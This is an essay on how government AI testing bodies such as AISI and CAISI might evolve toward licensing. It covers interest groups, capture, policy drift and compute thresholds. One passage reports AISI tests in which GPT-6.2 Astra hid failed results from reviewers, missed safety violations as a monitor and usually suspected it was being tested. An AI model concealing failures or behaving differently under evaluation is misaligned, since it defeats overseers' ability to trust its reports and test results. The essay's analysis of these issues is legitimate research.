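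| Group | Position on testing | Position on power to block | Closest category |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | More money for the centre, then compulsory tests | Opposed in June 2026; no agency veto proposed since | Testing only |
| Anthropic | Compulsory tests, at first by private evaluators | In favour, with strict limits | Testing and blocking |
| Companies defending open models | Mixed; some give the centre access | Against broad limits on open models | No common position; some may want neither |
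| Private evaluators | In favour of audits, less clearly of a large government tester | No common position | Unclear |
| Scale AI | Wants to build more tests | Leaves the decision to government | Testing only |
| Signatories of the September letter | Compulsory independent audits | Binding standards, no explicit veto | Between testing only and blocking |
| Security agencies | Value early access | Not clearly stated | Unclear |

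No group in the table clearly wants neither testing nor blocking. This probably reflects how little voluntary testing has cost anyone so far.

### Did testing create these allies?

Most of these groups were active before governments began testing models. Consumer Reports dates from 1936, Public Citizen from 1971 and the Future of Life Institute from 2014. OpenAI wanted licensing in 2023 and opposed it three years later, after governments had tested its models. Testing may have contributed to this change by giving the company a milder form of oversight to support. The arrival of an administration hostile to regulation explains the change at least as well, and Axios reported OpenAI's shift in tone in that context.

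The groups mainly cite events to explain their positions. The September letter cites whistleblower accounts and a summer of incidents involving AI agents, but no test result from CAISI or AISI. Lehane wrote that OpenAI had reconsidered some state bills because of a recent jump in capabilities. Amodei gave a similar reason for moving beyond transparency. Companies benefit from presenting a change of position as a response to new facts, so their explanations are not conclusive. But they could have cited government tests just as easily, and that would have flattered officials whose support they wanted.

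Polls also suggest that public concern came before government testing. The Pew Research Center found that 38% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in December 2022. That rose to 52% by August 2023, three months before the British and American testing bodies opened, and was little changed at 50% in June 2025. The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 is a much more likely cause of the increase than testing. But Pew asked about AI in daily life, so the results don't show whether people wanted models tested or blocked.

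Public alarm about AI had become an electoral issue by late 2026. ABC News described growing anxiety about AI agents that escaped their makers' control. After the midterm elections, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reported the view that voters had signalled that they were "unhappy about AI". Wilson's scheme would predict more room for licensing at such a moment, whether or not a testing body had already made licensing easier to adopt.

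Lobbying figures are harder to interpret. Federal disclosures show that OpenAI's spending rose from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024, and Anthropic's from $280,000 to $720,000. The increases coincided with the first full year of government testing, but both companies were growing fast and also lobbied on subjects such as energy and computer chips.

Testing is more likely to have created some of the newer interest groups. Scale's partnership could not have existed without the centre, and evaluators that use AISI's free software have a reason to want it maintained. These groups are small, and the benefit they get is more testing. So far there is only weak evidence that testing has created any group that campaigns for licensing.

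### How the industry's growth could narrow the choices

Meanwhile, the companies are becoming more powerful. In the race that Callander describes, officials may learn which rules they need only after the industry has become strong enough to defeat them. That strength comes from money, how many voters work for the industry or its suppliers, where those voters live, and whether the public likes the industry.

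A simple example, not from his paper, shows how testing could affect the race. Suppose the industry's political strength starts at 1 and doubles every year, and the legislature can overcome opposition of up to 10. The industry passes that limit after about 3.3 years. Officials who need four years to learn which rule is right would be too late, but they could still act if a testing body let them learn it in three.

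But testing might also help the industry grow, for example by reassuring customers. If its strength then doubled every nine months, it would pass the limit after about two and a half years, and three years of learning would again be too slow. An independent agency that is harder to pressure could raise the limit from 10 to 20, which would extend the time to about 3.2 years. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured either speed. The example only shows that faster learning is not enough if testing also speeds up the industry's growth.

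Callander acknowledges that officials could safely wait to regulate if they could learn about harms in a laboratory before the industry grew. Testing bodies attempt this. They can measure whether a model helps a novice make a weapon, but not what happens to jobs or elections when millions of people use it. Callander's model is therefore a stronger argument against waiting to regulate social harms than against waiting to regulate the dangers that AISI and CAISI already test for.

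Money also brings political power less reliably than the example assumes. AI developers have plenty of money, but they employ relatively few people, many of them in California, and the public has become wary of them. Politicians can therefore find it more useful to oppose the industry even as it grows richer.

When the first companies lobby for standards that suit their own technology, Callander expects later ones to copy their approach so that nobody can use the standards against them. Promising alternatives then go untried. The same could happen in AI testing. The Institute for Security and Technology noted that, under OpenAI's plan, the American centre would develop the methods it lacks together with the companies it measures. A test designed around today's leading models might not suit a safer system that works differently.

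One of his remedies is to keep the industry divided, so that rival companies lobby against each other and reveal information that officials need. AI developers are already divided over blocking and open models. But OpenAI and Anthropic both propose compulsory testing and outside evaluation, and a bill limited to those two measures would face much weaker organised opposition than one that created a licence.

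## The testing body's own interests: when it seeks more power and when it prefers none

The officials who run a testing body, like companies and campaign groups, have a stake in what follows voluntary testing, because they have careers, budgets and working relationships to protect. Ministers are likely to ask their advice before creating a licence, so the officials are well placed to argue for a power to block releases if they want one. If they prefer their work as it is, licensing loses what might have been its best-informed supporters.

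### What testers would give up

Testers would probably lose some of the help they now get from developers if their results could block a launch. An engineer at an AI company can now explain an odd result or repair a faulty connection in an afternoon, and has little reason to refuse when the worst outcome is an awkward report. With a launch at stake, the company's lawyers would want to check what the engineer told the government.

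Some recruits would also like licensing work less. The AI Security Institute describes its job as research that enables governance, and the journal *Science* published its study of how AI models persuade people. Staff at a licensing authority would face more deadlines and appeals and publish less. The political scientist Patrick Dunleavy argued in 1991 that senior officials often prefer a small, expert organisation close to ministers to a large one with routine duties, even if the large one has a bigger budget. J. Edgar Hoover, for example, kept the FBI out of drug enforcement for decades, partly because he feared the work would corrupt his agents.

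Regulators also take more blame. In *The Blame Game* (2011), Christopher Hood argued that the public punishes failures more than it rewards successes, so officials and politicians organise their work to limit blame. They may change how they present events, who is formally responsible, or which procedures they follow. A body that only reports its findings already has much of this protection.

Suppose a licensing authority approves 18 models a year, and each has a 1% chance of later causing a serious disaster. Over five years it approves 90 models, and the chance that at least one of them causes a disaster is 1 − 0.99⁹⁰, or about 60%. If strict licensing halved the risk from each model, the authority would have done its job well, but the chance would still be about 36%.

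By Hood's argument, however, a minister who personally decides whether to block a model takes the blame for a mistake, and so may prefer to hand the decision to an independent regulator. A testing body could therefore receive a power that its staff never requested.

Legal power appeals to testing bodies because it stops developers from shutting them out. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a test with the developer's willing help is worth 10 points to the testing body and a compelled test is worth 7. With a legal right of access, the body tests every important model and averages 7 points per model. Without that right, it does better only if developers offer it more than 70% of their important models. If the law also makes the body decide on releases, and blame for those decisions takes away 2 points per model, that threshold falls to 50%. This illustrates why officials who start losing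 access might ask for a right to test long before they ask for a power to block releases.

### Older theories of regulators and their industries

Marver Bernstein's *Regulating Business by Independent Commission* (1955) describes a life cycle of regulatory commissions, based on American examples such as the railway regulator. In the first phase, reformers campaign for a law, often for twenty years or more. The new commission is zealous but inexperienced, and it faces an organised industry with good lawyers. As the public loses interest, the commission grows more cautious and comes to see problems as the industry does. In old age it mostly protects existing arrangements, until a scandal or emergency forces a change.

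If Bernstein is right, a testing body should want power most in its early years. AISI and CAISI are only three years old, so supporters of licensing should worry if neither wants more power now. But neither body began with a campaign to control an industry, and public concern about AI has been growing. Old agencies can also turn against the rules they enforce. In the late 1970s the American aviation regulator, by then about forty years old, pressed for deregulation under its chairman, Alfred Kahn, although most airlines opposed it.

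Philip Selznick's *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949) explains how an organisation's aims can change without anyone bribing or threatening its staff. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal agency that built dams and sold electricity, needed local support to survive. It let the state agricultural colleges and their allies run its farm programme, and they defended the agency in return. But the agency took their side against another federal body that was helping poor tenant farmers, and gave up its policy of keeping wide strips of public land around its reservoirs. Selznick called this co-optation. An organisation brings outside groups into its decision-making to reduce a threat, and those groups change what it does.

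A testing body that needs access could similarly give way on the subjects that matter most to developers and remain strict about everything else. AISI may have done this when it chose not to compare developers in its trends report. But it has also published unflattering results about named models, including OpenAI's, which is evidence against that interpretation.

### AISI's position on regulation

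AI companies were involved in AISI from the beginning. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) traces the institute to a 2023 Downing Street meeting between Prime Minister Rishi Sunak and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Sunak recalled that the pace of development had surprised even them. The companies' early involvement made cooperation easier and meant that AISI did not face a hostile industry, as the young commissions Bernstein describes did.

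Ministers said at the outset that the AI Security Institute (AISI) would not be a regulator, and its own position has not changed. In October, its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warned that AI progress had outpaced several of the practices developers use to manage risk, and that risks were now emerging while models were still in development. But it said AISI was "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers". AISI proposed to work with them on best practice, which could later inform formal technical standards.

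AISI published this document the day after the Telegraph reported that Washington had dropped its request for companies to withhold new models. By the reasoning in the example above, temporarily losing access should have made legal powers more attractive to AISI. But AISI had only just regained access, so it also had good reason not to alarm the companies. The timing may be a coincidence, since the document responds to a speech the Prime Minister gave on 22 September.

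Losing access can also embarrass the government. AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* reported that the Liberal Democrat leader, Ed Davey, questioned Andy Burnham in the Commons about Anthropic's decision to withhold a model. Such embarrassment gives ministers a reason to repair relations with the company quickly, so developers may have more influence over AISI than its formal independence implies.

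Research partnerships increase this dependence. AISI has testing arrangements with developers and also an agreement with Google DeepMind for joint research. A researcher who needs a company's cooperation to finish a paper has more to lose from a quarrel than a tester who needs one model for a few weeks. If AISI became a regulator, it would probably have to end such projects or separate the people who work on them from those who judge the company's products.

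It is hard to tell from AISI's statements what its staff want, because they are civil servants, and under long-standing rules civil servants who appear before MPs speak for their ministers. Those ministers do not want a testing law. *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (Business Quarter, 2026) reports that in early December the Business Secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected calls for compulsory independent testing and warned that Britain could lose access to foreign technology if it legislated alone. An AISI director who disagreed could tell Reynolds in private but could hardly campaign against him.

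AISI has also made little effort to win Parliament's support. On 7 September the Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained to Henry de Zoete, AISI's director, that he had not confirmed a meeting it had requested in July, almost two months earlier. The delay is only weak evidence that he does not want Parliament to give AISI new powers, because Parliament's summer break fell in those two months and he may have needed ministers' permission.

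Others have sought powers for AISI. The campaign group ControlAI proposes turning it into an independent regulator that can enforce safety standards, and argues that the government has already promised to move it from an advisory to a statutory role. However, a statute could protect AISI from abolition without giving it any power over developers. In November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee noted that AISI "is not a regulator" and treated this as a weakness in British law. But the committee wanted the government, which is accountable to Parliament, to decide which risks are acceptable, so any new powers it recommends may not go to AISI.

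Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest instead that AISI rely less on fragile access. They want it to support Britain's private testing firms, for example by helping to set the requirements for firms that evaluate AI in critical infrastructure. The national accreditation service would then certify those firms. AISI could also do more research on how to verify what AI systems and developers are doing. Ministers would have to widen AISI's mandate for this. The plan would give AISI influence over standards without making it judge individual models, and a new set of businesses would have an interest in defending it.

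### From safety to security

AISI's founding document, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, covers a wide range of dangers, including disruption to jobs, unaccountable power in the hands of a few people, and damage to trust in society. When ministers replaced "Safety" with "Security" in the institute's name on 14 February 2025, they emphasised crime and national security and said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Critics feared it would also neglect the risk of people losing control of AI.

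That fear has not come true. Kyle, then the minister responsible, wrote to Parliament that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from people who misuse them. AISI has since published more research on whether people can monitor and control AI agents. The narrower mission may even make a future power to block easier to write into law, because legislators agree more easily about biological weapons than about bias. But security work involves more secrecy, which makes it harder for the public to see why such a power might be necessary.

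The international network of testing bodies has also changed its name. It began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The new name covers measuring what models can do but not deciding whether they are safe. Members may have chosen it partly to keep the American centre involved, since "safety" had fallen out of favour in Washington.

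### The directors' letter to the Prime Minister

*Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (De Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) is the most direct evidence of what AISI's leaders ask for when they have the Prime Minister's attention. The letter, dated 29 November 2026, is from AISI's director and research director. The passages that Burnham read to MPs and the longer extracts quoted in *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) contain no request for new powers. The rest of the four-page letter may contain one, but reporters would probably have led with it.

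The directors warned Burnham that nobody knows how to ensure that a model consistently does what its developers intend. They cited Anthropic's figures showing that AI led 26% of the company's research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. They also described AISI's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra, in which the model hid failed results from reviewers. When the model reviewed transcripts, it missed known safety violations in 19% of them, and in 51% when it could also see the chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out as it works). In 85% of runs, it suspected it was being tested.

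These results could explain AISI's caution even if it isn't protecting its own position. If a model usually suspects it is being tested, its good behaviour during the test is weak evidence of how it will behave afterwards. Testers who know this may be willing to report dangers they have found but unwilling to certify that a model has none. A licence would not have to guarantee safety, but after an accident the official who granted it would struggle to convince the public of that.

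Hood's theory also fits the letter. The directors have put their warning in writing, so if a disaster follows, MPs will ask Burnham what he did about it. There is no evidence that they wrote the letter for this purpose, and they may simply have believed he needed to know.

The letter shows that AISI's directors are willing to alarm the government. It doesn't show that they are willing to oppose the companies, or that AISI has not adopted the industry's outlook, because some of the leading companies were also warning the government. According to the transcript published by Byrne, Burnham told MPs that people in the companies had told him intervention was necessary.

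AISI gained influence that day but no legal authority. Burnham said it would publish details of proposed international standards before the G20 meeting in Miami on 14 and 15 December, and he will chair a new cabinet committee on AI. Under his proposal, independent experts might work inside AI companies. If AISI supplied them, they would see far more than they can from outside, but they would also work every day alongside the companies' employees, where the kind of gradual accommodation Selznick described is most likely.

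### CAISSI's names and its link to the White House

The American centre's mission changed when it was first renamed. As the US AI Safety Institute, it developed tests and guidance to support President Biden's policy on AI risk. When the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it in June 2025, he complained that earlier officials had used national security as a pretext for regulation. The centre kept testing models for risks such as hacking and biological weapons, but it also took on defending American companies against foreign rules. This is close to conversion, because a body created to make AI safer now had to promote the industry as well.

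The later change, which put "Super Intelligence" in the name, seems to have affected the mission much less. The centre still depends on voluntary agreements, and other departments adopted the same vocabulary. Neither change gave it power over developers. Each may have taken some staff time and made the centre's future look less certain to potential recruits.

An agency can find it hard to both promote and regulate an industry. The US Atomic Energy Commission did both for nuclear power until Congress divided its work between two bodies in 1974. If Congress made CAISI a licensing authority without changing its mission, the same officials would defend American AI companies abroad and decide whether those companies could release their products.

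On 8 November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, a looser arrangement than a formal transfer. No published rule sets out which results the White House may see first, whether it may ask for changes, or what staff should do if the White House and the Commerce Department give conflicting instructions.

Critics say the arrangement threatens the centre's independence. An administration in dispute with a developer could press testers to look harder at that developer's models, or to go easier on a company it favours. CAISI's staff are badly placed to resist, because their acting director also runs NIST and Congress has never established the centre in law.

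For the centre's staff, however, closeness to the White House could be the best way to influence decisions. The June order had given the centre only a marginal role in the new framework. If CAISI's testers report to the people who decide whether to ask a company to delay a release, their findings might affect that release immediately, without a new statute. A testing body can also be openly close to the head of government. In May 2026, Jade Leung publicly held two roles in Britain, as AISI's chief technology officer and as an AI adviser to the Prime Minister.

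Both readings can be true, because the centre's findings may have more influence while its staff have less freedom to reach their own conclusions. If the White House delayed a release because of the centre's tests, that would be a sign of influence, while a finding that changed after officials saw it would suggest the centre had lost independence. The centre no longer publishes its reports on particular systems, so outsiders may not learn if either happens.

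Closeness to the White House could also weaken CAISI's interest in licensing. Its officials, like those at the security agencies, might find quiet requests more convenient than a public process with appeals.

### People who move between testers and developers

Testing bodies have hired several prominent people from AI companies, who brought knowledge that the government could hardly have found elsewhere. Leung worked at OpenAI before joining AISI. Geoffrey Irving, a former researcher at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, became AISI's chief scientist. Paul Christiano had led alignment research at OpenAI several years before he became head of AI safety at the American institute.

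People have also moved from government to AI developers. Elizabeth Kelly, the American institute's first director, joined Anthropic in 2025. Sunak, who founded AISI, became a paid adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft the same year. Irving has also left AISI, though not for one of the leading developers. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026), the witness list for a hearing in October, gives his new post as chief scientist of an organisation called Resolution. At the same hearing, Lord Booth-Smith, once Sunak's chief of staff, spoke for Anthropic, and de Zoete, once Sunak's AI adviser, spoke for AISI.

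The clearest official complaint is about Matt Clifford, who did not work as a tester. Clifford, a former AI adviser to the Prime Minister, took a lobbying role at Anthropic while remaining chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds research. In the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), Chi Onwurah, who chairs the science committee, called this a "clear conflict of interest". She asked what would stop commercially valuable information from reaching Anthropic, and whether some conflicts were too serious for Clifford to handle by stepping aside from particular decisions.

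These cases show that the people who make AI policy and those who test or sell AI come from the same small circle, but not how common such moves are. Nobody has published figures on how many AISI or CAISI employees came from developers, left for them, or went to universities or other parts of government. A list of well-known names also exaggerates the problem, because reporters are more likely to notice a director who joins Anthropic than an engineer who joins a hospital.

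Research on other agencies suggests that the prospect of a job in industry affects officials differently depending on their work. Ed deHaan and colleagues (2015) studied lawyers at the US financial markets regulator and found that those who later joined firms defending companies had, on average, pursued cases more aggressively. A lawyer can impress a future employer by being a tough opponent. But Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann (2018) found that American patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them.

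An AI tester today is more like the lawyer, because finding a serious flaw is a good way to impress a developer. A licensing official would be more like the patent examiner, able to grant or refuse a developer a favour. Staff moves to developers that do little harm in a testing body could therefore become a serious problem if the same people began to decide on licences. Congress or Parliament could require a waiting period before such officials join a company they have licensed, but this would make recruiting them even harder.

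### Has the industry captured either body?

Daniel Carpenter and David Moss's *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014) warns against calling an agency captured merely because it is friendly to industry. Carpenter and Moss require evidence that policy has shifted away from the public interest and towards the industry's, and that the industry deliberately caused the shift. An accuser must therefore first define the public interest in terms that others could dispute.

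| What an accuser must show | AISI | CAISSI |
|---|---|---|
| What policy would best serve the public | Disputed: legal powers could reduce voluntary cooperation | Disputed, with more disagreement about the cost to innovation |
| A move towards the industry's interests | Little sign of one, since access was voluntary from the start | Yes in its mission since June 2025, and arguably in the end of its public reports |
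| That the industry intended and caused the move | No direct evidence | No direct evidence; the president's own policy is a sufficient explanation |

Neither body meets this standard, though CAISI comes closer. The White House made the request that most reduced AISI's access, and politicians also imposed the name changes and the new reporting line in Washington. So far, elected governments have done more than developers to redirect both bodies.

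James Kwak's chapter in the same book describes a subtler process that he calls cultural capture. Regulators may come to share an industry's assumptions because they admire its people, move in the same circles and think of themselves as the same kind of expert. The career histories of AISI's and CAISI's staff make this plausible. Cultural capture is very hard to prove, since a tester who agrees with a developer may simply be right.

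Carpenter and Moss also distinguish strong capture, in which the public would be better off with no regulation, from weak capture, in which regulation still helps but less than it should. Even if developers have softened AISI's work somewhat, the public still benefits when it finds flaws before release. But a company has much less reason to influence a body that can only write reports than one that can keep its product off the market. AISI's three years of voluntary access without proven capture are therefore weak evidence that its officials would withstand the pressure on a licensing authority.

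## When the mandate stays fixed and the technology moves

A testing body can lose influence over an industry that has never tried to capture it. Its mandate usually specifies which models it may examine, at what stage and for which dangers. If developers change how they build and use models while those terms stay the same, the body covers less every year, although nobody has voted to weaken it. Political scientists call this drift, and they developed the theory mainly by studying American social insurance.

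### Hacker's theory of drift

Hacker (2004), in *Privatizing Risk without Privatizing the Welfare State*, argued that American welfare programmes had come to protect people against a smaller share of their risks, because those risks had changed while most of the rules had stayed the same. Most scholars had concluded that the system had survived, since Congress had repealed few programmes despite decades of conservative attacks.

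His clearest example is the Employee Retirement Income Security Act (ERISA), which Congress passed in 1974 mainly to regulate company pensions. A little-noticed clause exempted health plans from state regulation if the employer paid the medical bills directly instead of buying insurance. Large employers rushed to set up such plans, which also spared them from sharing costs with other firms' workers. The clause later hindered states that tried to extend coverage. To keep the exemption, employers only had to stop Congress from revising the law, which was fairly easy given their lobbying strength, the complexity of the subject and the many points at which a bill can fail in Washington.

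Between 1979 and 1998, the share of workers with health insurance from their own employer fell from 66% to 54%. Among the lowest-paid fifth, it fell from almost 42% to just over 26%. Hacker blames the clause for only part of this decline and gives more weight to medical costs, which rose much faster than wages. The case is political because employers and their allies defeated every attempt to revisit the exemption, and a similar coalition defeated President Clinton's plan to extend coverage.

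Hacker, Pierson and Thelen (2015), in *Drift and conversion*, define drift as what happens when people deliberately hold a rule in place while its surroundings change. Their example is the federal minimum wage, which loses value as prices rise unless Congress raises it. They expect drift where a rule's effects depend heavily on circumstances, where the rule has no built-in way to be updated, and where opponents can easily block an update.

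Hacker has not always required drift to be deliberate. His 2004 article allowed that some drift is wholly inadvertent. Galvin and Hacker (2020), in *The Political Effects of Policy Drift*, state that drift does not require active blocking, because lawmakers may lack the votes for an update or give priority to something else. Under that broad definition, any outdated AI rule is a case of drift. But a legislature can repair a neglected rule as soon as it finds the time, whereas a rule that an industry defends will probably stay out of date until the balance of power changes. It is therefore useful to call the neglected rule obsolete and reserve "political drift" for cases where somebody has blocked an update.

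Proving that somebody did so is difficult. *Reassessing Policy Drift* (Waddan, Béland and Rocco, 2015) points out that Hacker's concept is demanding for researchers because they must study things that did not happen.

Hacker also predicted that the kind of change depends on whether officials can repurpose a rule from within and on how hard it is to pass a new law.

| | Officials can easily reinterpret the rule | Officials have little room to reinterpret it |
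|---|---|---|
| **New laws are hard to pass** | Conversion | Drift |
| **New laws are easy to pass** | Formal revision | Layering |

New federal laws are hard to pass in the United States, so a loosely worded mandate such as CAISI's should be open to conversion. The Commerce Secretary did redirect it in 2025 without a vote in Congress. Officials have no such freedom with a number written into a statute, so a rule based on one is more likely to drift.

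### The computing threshold

California's SB 53, the state's 2025 law on advanced AI, defines a frontier model as one that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. New York's RAISE Act uses the same threshold, and both states took it from President Biden's 2023 executive order. At the time, 10²⁶ operations was about five times outside researchers' estimate for training GPT-4, the leading model.

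Legislators chose computing power because it is easy to measure before anyone has tested the model. But what they care about is what the model can do, and developers keep finding ways to get more ability from the same computing. If efficiency grows by a factor of g each year, a model trained with 10²⁶ operations after t years is as capable as one that would have needed

10²⁶ × gᵗ

operations in the year the law was written. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put many benchmarks on a single scale and estimated that g is about six. A model exactly at the threshold is then worth 6 × 10²⁶ of the older operations after one year and 3.6 × 10²⁷ after two. Looked at the other way, a developer could match the original threshold model with about 1.7 × 10²⁵ operations after one year and 2.8 × 10²⁴ after two.

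The result depends heavily on g. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) cites an older estimate of about three, based on data from 2012 to 2023 that covered only the first stage of training. It estimates 16 to 60 for 2023 to 2025 by tracking the models that reached each level of ability with the least computation.

| Efficiency gain per year | What 10²⁶ operations are worth after two years | Operations needed after two years to match the original threshold model |
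|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 9 × 10²⁶ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ |
| 6 times | 3.6 × 10²⁷ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ |
| 16 times | 2.6 × 10²⁸ | 3.9 × 10²³ |
| 60 times | 3.6 × 10²⁹ | 2.8 × 10²² |

MIRI's method suits this question better than an average would, because a threshold fails as soon as one efficient developer can get under it. However, some developers gain their efficiency by training on the outputs of stronger models. They can do this only after someone else has built the stronger model, probably above the threshold, so the higher rates may overstate how quickly a wholly new danger could fall outside the law.

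Even at the middle estimate of sixfold growth, the computing threshold loses a third of its value in under three months. The federal minimum wage, another rule that drifted, took about sixteen years after 2009 to lose a third of its purchasing power.

The problem had already arrived by December 2026, when Anthropic disclosed roughly how much computation its recent models had used. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report by 机器之心, cites Sam McCandlish, the company's chief architect, as saying that most of the Claude models it released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and many took far fewer. Some of these models had advanced the frontier. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post by backslashN on the forum LessWrong, reports McCandlish's clarification that the figure includes reinforcement learning, which California's law also counts.

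The threshold therefore covers too little, and models trained below it may be as capable as the law's original targets or more so. Cheaper chips will let more companies exceed 10²⁶ operations, including some well behind the leaders, so the threshold could in principle also cover too much. That is less worrying, because any model they build above the threshold will still be more capable than the ones legislators had in mind.

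The gap in coverage may be smaller than Anthropic's statement suggests. In a reply to backslashN, the commenter Vladimir Nesov guessed that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, still exceed 10²⁶ operations and that some of the smaller Opus models fall below. If so, the law still covers the models most likely to be dangerous. Some of its duties also apply to companies rather than to individual models. A large developer that has trained even one model above that threshold must publish a safety framework, but it must give the state a transparency report only for each new frontier model. Anthropic would therefore still need a safety framework, even if many of its releases required no report.

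This was foreseeable. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier California bill in 2024, he objected that a rule based on size could miss smaller models that were just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which has the same threshold.

### Thirty days

The American framework of June 2026 also sets a fixed limit of 30 days on the government's early access to a model. That is about a sixth of the time between releases for a developer that releases a new model every six months, but more than two-thirds for one that releases a new model every six weeks.

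Developers seem to be moving towards shorter intervals between models. Anthropic's chart of its own progress, which 机器之心 describes, includes internal models from August, September and November. AISI reported on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September and had tested its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, by the end of November. As the interval shrinks, a 30-day test takes up a larger part of a developer's lead over competitors, so the developer has more reason to ask for a shorter one.

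Officials could agree to cut tests to ten days and then to five without amending the order, because it sets 30 days as a maximum. Had it set a minimum, someone would have had to amend the order to allow shorter tests, which would have made the reduction visible.

Testers may meanwhile need more time. Suppose a model now needs one day for one attempt at the hardest task in a test, and that this time doubles every eight months, like the length of hacking tasks in AISI's results. After a little over three years, one attempt would take all 30 days. Testers can run many attempts at once, but they can't divide one long attempt among several computers in the same way. Faster models would delay this, so the date is only illustrative.

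### Models that companies use before release

Testing just before release made sense when a model could not do much harm until it was released. Developers now use their newest models internally to write code and run experiments, sometimes for months before release. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* acknowledges that companies increasingly use AI systems to build the next versions of those systems, and that the public cannot see this.

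By early December, Anthropic had not released any of the three internal models on its chart. The November model scored well above Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest public model. A government test triggered by release would not yet have applied to any of the three, though Anthropic may have shown them to testers voluntarily. A company that delays a release out of caution would unintentionally postpone the government's test too, while its own staff could keep using the model.

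Outside evaluators have begun to examine work inside AI companies. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, a non-profit evaluator, examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely and disclose whether Anthropic had removed anything. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, explaining that it could help other developers move faster. Anthropic also plans to place evaluators from several organisations inside the company, with access similar to that of its own risk staff. These placements would narrow the gap for as long as Anthropic allowed them.

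California's law addresses part of the problem. It requires large developers to regularly send the state's emergency office a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using frontier models internally. The state does not test the models itself, and the requirement again applies only above 10²⁶ operations. Still, legislators noticed the gap and wrote a rule for it, which is evidence that mandates need not always lag behind the technology.

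### Mandates that cover only hacking

The June order selects models by their hacking abilities alone, so its framework would not cover a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking. CAISI could still test that model under a separate voluntary agreement.

For now this gap may be fairly small. The leading models are general-purpose, so a model that is unusually good at biology is often good at hacking too. The gap would grow if developers released more specialised models. Biden's order, since revoked, had covered one such case by setting a much lower threshold, 10²³ operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

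The order has covered only hacking since Trump signed it, so its omission of other risks is a choice about scope, not drift. The omission could become drift if biological or loss-of-control risks grew while the framework stayed the same. Companies' internal use of models is closer to drift, because they rely on unreleased models much more than they did when governments first arranged to test models before release.

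### Who gains, and has anyone blocked an update?

Each gap benefits somebody. Developers whose models fall below the computing threshold have fewer reports to publish, and all developers gain from short tests and from keeping their internal use private. Security agencies may prefer a framework limited to hacking, because it keeps decisions with hacking specialists. CAISSI's budget stayed the same for three years while the number of models grew, which suits anyone who wants less testing.

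But companies can benefit from the computing threshold without having obstructed changes to it. Anthropic gains from the threshold as much as anyone, yet it published the information that exposed the problem, and its policy framework proposes a threshold ten times lower. There appears to have been no public fight over lowering California's threshold, and the law has been in force only since January 2026. The threshold is therefore becoming obsolete, but it is not yet a case of political drift.

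Attempts to stop states from making rules at all are a more serious warning. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing many state AI laws, which the Senate removed by 99 votes to 1. Had it survived, states' rules could have gone out of date without states being able to enforce new ones. OpenAI and the sponsors of a broad House bill still want federal law to override state laws. Anthropic, by contrast, asked Congress in June not to block state rules unless it passed a rigorous federal law on catastrophic risks, according to Sunil's *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations* (2026). Its later draft bill would override some state laws, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), a blog's summary of Politico's reporting.

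A federal law that set a fixed threshold and barred states from regulating the same risks could repeat the history of ERISA. Companies that benefited as the threshold became outdated would only have to keep Congress from amending the law, and states could not try other rules. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) similarly argues that Anthropic's draft could forestall stronger regulation later. Hashim does not show that Anthropic intends this, but its intent would not be decisive, because other companies could defend the ban on state regulation once it existed, as employers did with an ERISA exemption that had attracted little notice in 1974.

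Outdated rules can also help the supporters of stronger ones. Galvin and Hacker studied four American policies and found that drift mobilises the people it harms. New groups form around the problems, and old ones look for second-best solutions in places their opponents do not control. This process eventually led to major legislation in health care and welfare, but not in labour law or disability insurance. AI safety groups have already turned to state legislatures, and a threshold that misses leading models gives them an argument that is easy to explain. They may ask for licensing or only for a lower threshold, and a lower threshold may well satisfy most legislators.

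### Updating a rule without a new law

The best counterargument is that agencies often adjust rules themselves, as the FDA did for medical devices that contain AI. Under its older approach, a manufacturer that significantly changed a device needed a new authorisation, a requirement very poorly suited to software that keeps learning. The agency now accepts a "predetermined change control plan", which Rost notes is meant for devices that evolve after deployment. The manufacturer describes in advance which changes it expects to make and how it will test them. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again.

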